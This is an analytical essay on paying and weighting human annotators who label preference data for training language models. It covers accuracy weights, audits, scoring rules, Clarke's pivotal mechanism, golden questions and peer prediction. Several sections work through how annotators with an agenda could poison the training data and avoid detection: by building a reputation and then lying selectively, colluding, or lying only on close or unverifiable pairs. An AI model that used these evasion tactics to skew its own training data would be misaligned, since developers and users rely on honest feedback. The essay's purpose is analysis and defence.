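The guarantee weakens for groups, because t people together can multiply a probability by up to e^(tη). One person who supplies t labels can have the same effect if the developer protects each label rather than each annotator. With η = 0.0001, someone who controls 6,500 labels could almost double the chance of the outcome she wants. Protecting each annotator instead prevents this but requires more noise.

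A cap on influence, like rounding the label counts, removes most of the reason to lie but gives annotators no positive reason to be honest.

### Weights that depend on past accuracy

A developer can also try to make honesty pay in influence. Hao and Duan proposed a rule for models that a company updates repeatedly, for example every week. Annotators report how likely they think it is that one answer is better than another. After each update, the company learns which answer was better and multiplies each annotator's weight by

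1 − α × (her average squared error),

where α is a small number that sets how fast weights change. Everyone's weight falls, but accurate annotators lose less and so gain a larger share of the total.

When annotators lose weight based on their squared errors, an annotator can expect to keep the most weight by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the first answer is better. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 100%, it is 0.3, and if she reports 50%, it is 0.25.

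Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage exaggeration. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a rule that gives an annotator a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An annotator who believes the probability is 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 if she honestly reports 60%, and 0.6 if she reports 80% or more.

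In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan also criticize a common method that uses agreement among annotators to estimate both the right answers and each annotator's reliability, because annotators can gain weight by siding with the majority. Their own rule avoids this problem by relying on outside verification. They apply it to questions that sensors can settle later, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was in use. If the verification is wrong at most 5% of the time, an annotator's best report is within five percentage points of her true belief.

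Nobody can verify in this way whether a beef recipe is better than a lentil one. The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience shows which answer is better, but customers may disagree as much as annotators do.

The proofs of honesty also assume that annotators want as much weight as possible, whatever they use it for. This explains a disagreement about medians. Hao and Duan argued in 2024 that a median isn't truthful because each annotator wants her own report to be chosen and will try to guess where the median will fall, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about the final policy. An annotator who wants weight only to change the policy has a reason to use it at some point.

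Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate the quality of feedback from ordinary users, who are often careless and whose prompts a developer can't check one by one. The developer generates the two answers with different models, one known to be stronger. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who clicks at random will pick it 50% of the time, and someone halfway between will pick it 60% of the time. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices and trains only on labels from users above a threshold.

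The method targets carelessness rather than manipulation. It can also misclassify unusual taste as carelessness, since a user who likes the weaker model's style looks like someone who isn't reading. If it discards half of the labels, each remaining label has twice as much influence on average.

### Building up a reputation and spending it

In one of Hao and Duan's simulations, the most accurate of five annotators has more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. If she then started to lie, she could practically dictate the result on any prompt until her weight fell.

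The 2026 paper limits how long this can last. If a rival becomes more accurate by an average squared error of Δ, the rival's expected weight overtakes hers within about

ln(her weight / the rival's weight) / (αΔ)

rounds. Hao and Duan see this as quick adaptation, because even a large head start adds little to a logarithm. In their simulation's setting, however, α is about 0.053. If the annotator has ten times her rival's weight and her lies raise her average squared error by 0.25 relative to the rival's, the bound is about 172 rounds, or more than three years of weekly updates.

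She can make her reputation last longer by lying selectively. Each round of the simulation has 20 prompts. If she gives a completely wrong answer to one of them and matches her rival on the rest, her average error rises by only 0.05, and the bound grows to about 860 rounds, longer than the whole simulation. If she lies only on prompts that the company can't verify, she loses no weight. Losing weight in the last round also doesn't matter to her, because she won't need it again.

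A user can get past Cai and Li's filter in a similar way. Suppose she picks the stronger model's answer in 70 of 100 comparisons when she is honest. If she gives false labels on five of them, all about food, the count falls to 65 at worst, which still looks more like an attentive user than a careless one.

Such an annotator may give up almost nothing to build the reputation. If she only wants to change dietary advice, she has no wish to lie about traffic or computer code, and the company pays her for those honest labels. A developer could limit the damage by keeping separate weights for each subject, so that being accurate about traffic wouldn't give her more influence over recipes. But the developer would then have too little evidence to give anyone extra weight on questions whose answers they can't verify.

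## What payments have to outweigh

Limits on influence reduce what an annotator can gain from a false label. A developer can also raise what she loses by giving one, through a gap in pay between honest and false labels. She labels honestly if

g > δB + e − c.

Some annotators can work out with almost no effort which false label would help, so a cautious developer treats c as zero. The gap he needs then depends on why the annotator wants to lie. The table gives this gap for five cases, each with n labels and a single motive.

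| Annotator | Required gap per label | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Lone annotator, label of average weight | B/n | Vanishes |
| Lone annotator, label of weight w | wB/n | Vanishes if w stays the same |
| Group with a share s of the labels, one label and a stake of B per member | sB | Stays the same |
| Altruist who wants to benefit N users | Nb/n | Vanishes if N stays the same |
| Annotator who enjoys giving the false label | e | Stays the same |

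The altruist's b is the amount she would pay for one user to get the policy she prefers, and sB is the total value of one false label to the group's members.

The gap for a weighted label doesn't always vanish. If a doctor's label always carries 1% of the total weight, the gap stays at B/100 however many labels there are. The altruist's gap falls only if the number of labels grows faster than the number of users.

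Even for the lone annotator, the gaps summed over all n labels stay at about B. If the stake is $10,000, the developer needs a gap of $1 on each of 10,000 labels or one cent on each of a million. If the developer pays 50 cents a label and adds the gap as a bonus, the bonuses come to twice the payroll in the small dataset and 2% of it in the large one. The other totals can be far larger. For an altruist with 1.2 billion users in mind and b equal to one cent, the gaps must add up to $12 million.

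A penalty for false labels creates the same gap as a bonus for honest ones. If the developer can tell which labels are false, the penalty costs him less than the bonus, because honest annotators never incur it.

### Random audits

Suppose the developer checks 5% of labels at random and deducts $5 for each false one he finds. A false label then costs its annotator 25 cents on average. If her stake is $1,000 and there are 10,000 labels, lying gains her 10 cents, so the audit deters her. It doesn't deter someone who gets 30 cents' worth of satisfaction from the false label. It also doesn't deter a group with 10% of the labels and the same stake per member, because each false label is worth $100 to the group.

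To deter that group at the same rate of checking, the developer would have to deduct $2,000 for a false label. At 50 cents a label, that is the pay for 4,000 labels. Most annotators supply far fewer, so the developer could not collect it. The $5 audit deters a group of two, for whom a false label is worth 20 cents, but not a group of three.

These figures assume that members keep to their plan. A member who thinks only of herself has ten cents to gain and 25 cents to lose by following it, so the audit may be enough to deter a group that can't check what its members do.

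The audit also needs a checker who recognizes a false label. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers' choices only about 63% of the time. If a checker agrees with an honest label 63% of the time and with its opposite 37% of the time, the gap falls to

0.05 × $5 × (0.63 − 0.37) = 6.5 cents,

and the lone annotator with ten cents to gain lies after all. Honest annotators meanwhile lose about nine cents a label to mistaken penalties. The developer could restore the gap by raising the penalty to $20, but honest annotators would then lose 37 cents of every 50 they earn.

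There may be no payment gap to set for unpaid visitors. Cai and Li consider contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers infeasible for ordinary anonymous users.

### Graded reports

A label that favours one of two answers is either honest or false, so a large enough gap in payment between honest and false labels makes honesty the best choice. Some developers instead ask for a graded report, such as the probability that the first answer is better, which an annotator can misreport slightly.

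Without payments, an annotator may have no reason to stop at a slight exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in preference training where labels reflect how strongly annotators feel, she gains more the further she exaggerates, so she has no best report.

A quadratic score puts a limit on this. Suppose the developer can later establish which answer was better, and pays

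λ × (1 − (report − outcome)²),

where the outcome is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 otherwise. If the annotator believes the probability is p and reports r, she expects to lose λ(r − p)² compared with an honest report. Suppose she also gains a for each unit by which she raises her report, because she wants the policy to favour the first answer. She then chooses r to maximize

ar − λ(r − p)²,

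and her best report is p + a/(2λ).

With a = $0.10 and λ = $1, she shifts her report by 0.05, for example from the 70% she believes to 75%. This gains her half a cent through the policy and costs her a quarter of a cent in pay. A larger λ reduces the shift, but no finite λ removes it, because the gain is proportional to the shift while the loss in pay is proportional to its square, so a small enough shift always gains her more than it costs. At λ = $1, a shift of one percentage point gains her a tenth of a cent and costs her a hundredth of a cent.

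The most she can gain by shading her report is a²/(4λ), here a quarter of a cent, so she would report honestly if working out a lie took even slight effort. But if she and 10,000 annotators with the same leaning all shade their reports, their average report moves by five percentage points.

The quadratic score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets her highest expected score by reporting what she believes. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, points out that this holds only for people who don't mind risk and ignore any longer-term effects of their report. The payment scheme can create such effects. In Ban's example, an expert receives clues on Sunday and Tuesday about a number that everyone will learn on Wednesday, and the public receives a clue on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who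 sees two different clues can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert reveals his first clue on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday. If he hides it, he has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer on Tuesday and collect the reward. Ban's remedy is to make later predictions worth less.

### Compensation for an interest in the decision

An expert may also care about the decision her forecast leads to. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who wants to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the rental is worth $100 to the forecaster, and the mayor will rent the hall if he reports a chance of rain above 50%. If he believes the chance is 30%, he gains $100 by reporting 60%.

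The first of Boutilier's compensation rules pays the forecaster for what he loses by being honest. He gets $100 if the mayor chooses the park and nothing if she chooses the hall, so he ends up with the equivalent of $100 either way. He then gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. To give him a reason to be honest, the mayor can add a quadratic score for the accuracy of his forecast.

Boutilier proves that every rule under which honesty is the expert's best choice consists of an ordinary proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. The mayor could therefore charge the forecaster $100 when she hires the hall instead of paying him $100 when she doesn't, but he might then refuse to give a forecast. If he can refuse, and might hope that she will hire the hall anyway, the compensation may have to be as large as the greatest difference her decision can make to him.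 Boutilier concludes that a decision maker should look for experts who want what she wants, whose stake is small compared with hers, or whom she can require to answer. The expert doesn't need to know in advance how she will decide, as long as she promises to subtract from his score whatever benefit he gets from her decision.

Applied to labels, the rule would subtract δB from the annotator's pay. If a lentil label is worth ten cents to her through its effect on the policy, the developer pays her ten cents less for choosing lentils than for choosing beef. This needs no audit because the deduction depends only on her answer. But the developer has to know how much each annotator would gain from affecting the policy, and which answer would bring that gain. The same deduction would give an annotator with no stake in the policy a reason to choose beef when she prefers the lentil recipe.

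Boutilier also considers a decision maker who knows only a range of width u for what each possible decision is worth to the expert. If she subtracts any estimate within those ranges, he can gain at most 2u by misreporting. If she uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, he can gain at most u. A developer who knew each of an annotator's benefits to within a range four cents wide could therefore subtract the midpoints and rely on an audit for a further gap of just over four cents.

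For graded reports, the same limit on the expert's gain also limits how far he will depart from the truth. With a quadratic score for a yes-or-no forecast, a shift of r − p costs him λ(r − p)². He won't pay more than u, so the shift is at most √(u/λ). With u = $0.04 and λ = $1, that is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The bound is wide because the mayor's decision changes at a threshold, so a forecast that just crosses it can be worth the full $0.04 to him. If the decision changed gradually, with a total of $0.04 at stake between a report of 0 and a report of 1, he would shift his forecast by only 0.02.

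A lie harms the decision maker only if it crosses a threshold. Boutilier therefore suggests making the penalty for inaccuracy steep only near the thresholds, and steepest where the wrong decision would do the most harm. The decision maker could also choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the forecast. This removes the jump at each threshold, but she sometimes makes the worse decision.

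Compensation becomes more expensive with several experts. In some prediction markets, each forecaster pays the one whose forecast she replaces, so the organizer pays only the last forecaster. Boutilier finds that forecasters who care about the decision may not take part in such a market unless the organizer subsidizes more of the payments.

### Charging for the harm to others

A developer who doesn't know how much each annotator values a policy can ask them, and charge them based on their answers in a way that makes exaggeration unprofitable. The economist Edward Clarke proposed such a charge in 1971. In his pivotal mechanism, each participant pays for the harm her report does to everyone else.

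Suppose a company will release one of two models and asks people how much they would pay for the one they prefer. Without Clara, the vegetarian who labels to change the policy, the group favours the beef model by $40 in total. If Clara says the lentil model is worth $100 more to her, the company releases it and charges her $40, which is what the others lose. If she says $30, the company releases the beef model and she pays nothing. If the lentil model is really worth $30 more to her, claiming $100 would make her pay $40 for something worth $30. Her claim affects whether she pays but not how much, so she does best to state the true value.

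Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt the mechanism to groups that share the cost of training a model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward function. The developer chooses the policy that maximizes the groups' total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer, but not equal value, can always gain by understating the value of the one it likes least. With the pivotal payment, each group pays

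(others' welfare under the policy trained without it) − (others' welfare under the policy trained with it).

The others' welfare includes the penalty for moving the model. A group's final benefit is its own value plus the others' welfare, minus an amount that its report can't change. Training maximizes this sum when the group reports honestly, so the group can't do better by lying, whatever the others report.

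Suppose 60 vegetarians each value a policy that always recommends lentils $1 more than one that always recommends beef, and 40 meat-eaters have the opposite preference. The starting model recommends lentils half the time, and moving that share to x incurs a penalty of $100 × (x − ½)². The table shows what happens if the vegetarians claim to have 100 members.

| | Honest report (60) | False report (100) |
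|---|---|---|
| Lentil recipes under the trained policy | 60% | 80% |
| Value to the vegetarians | $36 | $48 |
| Payment | $9 | $25 |
| Value minus payment | $27 | $23 |

The lie gains the vegetarians $12 and costs them $16.

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism with the language model Llama-2 7B. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones; in another, the groups cared about different qualities of summaries. A group that exaggerated its size or made its preferences look more extreme got a policy it liked better, but its payment rose by more than it gained, so honesty was best in every case tested. The tests used only two simulated groups, and the mechanism chose among blends of models the researchers had already trained, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how people would behave.

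Charging thousands of annotators would be much harder. Calculating the exact payments requires an extra training run for each annotator, with that annotator left out, which would mean 3,603 extra runs for Community Alignment. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Using models saved during the main run requires no extra training but no longer guarantees that honesty is best. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee in theory, but some payments may become negative. The developer could deduct the charge from a fixed wage without changing annotators' incentives.

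The mechanism gives little protection against people who plan their reports together. If the 60 vegetarians take part individually and report honestly, each pays a quarter of a cent. Together they pay 15 cents, compared with $9 as one group. If they agree to claim a value of $1.67 instead of $1, lentils again rise from 60% to 80% of recipes. Each gains 20 cents and pays less than half a cent more, though none would gain by exaggerating alone.

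A pivotal payment also doesn't deter someone who enjoys making a false report. And it encourages honesty about a different question from the one most annotators answer. Clara would truthfully state how much she wants models to recommend lentils, and the developer would take this into account. But if he only wanted to know which recipe has clearer instructions, he wouldn't learn that from the mechanism.

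### Hidden test questions

Developers more often pay for accuracy on test questions whose answers they already know, also called golden questions. They mix these with ordinary questions and pay a bonus to annotators who do well enough on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good test question has a nearly certain answer and looks like an ordinary question. If the answer is a close call, even a careful annotator may get it "wrong", and annotators who can recognize the test questions can be careful only on those.

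To find suitable questions, they propose scoring unlabelled pairs with an existing reward model and keeping the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of the six human preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of pairs. They then compared these hidden questions with obvious instructions, such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 annotators on the platform Prolific. Annotators who answered all the hidden questions correctly were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and this difference was larger than for the obvious instructions. The experiment shows that hidden questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but it doesn't measure how much a bonus would improve anyone's work.

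Adding test questions reduces the developer's losses slowly. Liu and colleagues find that the gap between his result and what he could achieve by observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n here is the number of test questions. An annotator who knows she will pass comfortably can reduce her effort until she only just passes, so whether she passes remains uncertain even in a long test.

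Their model assumes that an annotator cares only about her pay and effort. An annotator with a stake in the policy can answer every test question correctly and lie elsewhere. Test questions need nearly certain answers, so an obviously close pair is unlikely to be one, and a false label on it costs her almost nothing in expected pay. Close pairs are also where a label changes the policy most when β is small. Even if 5% of all questions are tests and a wrong answer to one costs her $5, the resulting penalty, which averages 25 cents per false label across all questions, discourages lying only on clear-cut pairs.

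If a reward model supplies the answers to the test questions, annotators earn more by repeating its confident mistakes. Honest annotators could then lose pay for disagreeing with a model that earlier annotators had manipulated.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging annotators by their consistency with themselves rather than with an expert, because people legitimately differ and preference labels often have no true answer. It also finds that paying in proportion to measured quality works better than a single bonus for passing, as the developer's shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The paper is about annotators who are tired, careless or unqualified, not ones with an agenda. A bonus for consistency could pay a manipulator more than an honest annotator, because someone who always chooses the vegetarian recipe is perfectly consistent, while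 many honest people change their minds within days.

### Payments based on other annotators' answers

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can compare annotators with one another. The simplest method pays an annotator, say, 50 cents if her label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. If she expects 80% of her colleagues to label the beef recipe as clearer, she earns 40 cents on average by choosing it and 10 cents by choosing the lentil recipe, so she earns more by lying if she finds the lentil recipe clearer.

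Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is designed to avoid penalizing minority views. The developer uses each annotator's label to forecast a colleague's label and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose he knows from earlier data that a second annotator chooses lentils 40% of the time when the first chooses lentils, and 20% of the time when the first chooses beef. An annotator who prefers lentils and knows these figures believes there is a 40% chance that her colleague will choose lentils too. If she chooses lentils, the developer's forecast matches her belief, but if she chooses beef, he forecasts only 20%. With a quadratic score and λ = $1, the false label lowers her expected payment by 0.2² × $1, or four cents. A λ of more than $2.50 would outweigh a stake worth ten cents a label.

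This protection depends on the other annotators being honest. If they all choose beef without reading, the developer's forecast of 20% lentils is nearly right every time, and each of them earns 96 cents. Honest labels would earn them 82 cents on average.

A group with an agenda also weakens everyone else's incentive to answer honestly. Suppose 10% of annotators always choose lentils. A person who prefers beef then has a 28% chance of meeting a colleague who chooses lentils, instead of 20%, and her loss from lying falls from four cents to 0.8 cents. Once the group exceeds one eighth of the annotators, choosing lentils pays better whatever she thinks of the recipes, so the payments encourage people outside the group to choose lentils too.

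*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) presents payments that resist collusion, but only under restrictions. For example, some people must remain outside the colluding group, or all its members must follow the same strategy. Members who follow different strategies need more coordination, and they usually can't pay one another for taking a less profitable role. One person who controls many accounts avoids both difficulties because she chooses every account's strategy and receives all the payments.

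Real annotators may not respond to these payments as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a Mechanical Turk study by Gao and colleagues in which participants answered truthfully more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction payments. The paper suggests this may be partly because peer-prediction payments allow several stable patterns of behaviour, of which honesty is only one. Fixed pay gives people no reason to guess what others will say, but it also gives them no financial reason to be honest.

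### Paying for effort

An annotator who doesn't want to manipulate the policy may still choose an answer without reading either one. Her label affects the policy too little for that effect to justify reading carefully, so the developer also has to pay her to do so.

This can require much more money than preventing lies does. Suppose an annotator is paid per label and values her time at $28 an hour. Reading both answers takes a minute, worth about 47 cents, and raises her chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 80%. If the developer checks 5% of labels without error and deducts $5 for a wrong one, reading saves her only

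0.05 × $5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 7.5 cents.

The same audit gave her a 25-cent incentive not to falsify a label she had already thought about. To make reading worthwhile for her, the developer would have to deduct more than $31 for each wrong label he found.

Careless labels don't necessarily cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds that inconsistency in two preference datasets leans systematically in particular directions. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of these annotators may have read carefully but had no settled view, in which case paying them to take longer wouldn't help much.

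AI assistance makes it harder to induce effort with payments. In a common arrangement, a model suggests an answer and the annotator corrects it if necessary. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses the case in which the developer can't see how carefully she checks. If the AI is wrong with probability p, she can submit its suggestions unread and still be right with probability 1 − p. Checking improves her accuracy only when the AI has made a mistake, so the benefit to her of checking shrinks as p falls.

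Suppose a minute of checking always reveals any mistake, and she receives a fixed reward for each correct label. Checking is worthwhile to her only if the reward is at least 47 cents divided by p.

| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct label |
|---|---|
| 20% | $2.33 |
| 1% | $47 |
| 0.1% | $467 |

In 2025, Bastani and Cachon called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues prove that it affects every payment rule based only on the accuracy of the submitted answers, including ordinary test questions and checks for agreement between annotators. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to sustain a given level of effort. More complicated rules may need less, but for risk-neutral annotators the required pay still grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), so it rises without limit as the AI improves.

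The proposed solution is to plant wrong suggestions in a small share of tasks, ρ, and pay annotators a bonus for correcting them. In the example, with ρ = 5%, a bonus of $9.33 makes a minute of checking worthwhile however accurate the AI normally is. The bonuses cost the developer an average of 47 cents a task, which is what the annotator's time is worth. The developer can create these mistakes by altering correct suggestions or reusing mistakes that other annotators have found. The planted mistakes must look like natural ones, or people will check only the suspicious cases.

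Firms and workers can disagree about effort even when both know exactly how good the AI is. In the model of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a worker tries to maximize the number of projects that succeed and ignores what the firm pays to run the AI on each additional one. She therefore takes on more projects and gives each less attention than the firm would like.

Planted mistakes work best where the right answer is known. A developer can insert a wrong cooking temperature into a recipe summary and pay annotators who notice it. When two recipes are equally good, the developer can't plant a wrong suggestion about which one people prefer, so an annotator who sees that a pair is close can accept the AI's choice without risking a bonus. An annotator who wants more vegetarian recipes can also correct every planted mistake, collect every bonus and still choose the vegetarian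 one whenever a pair is close.
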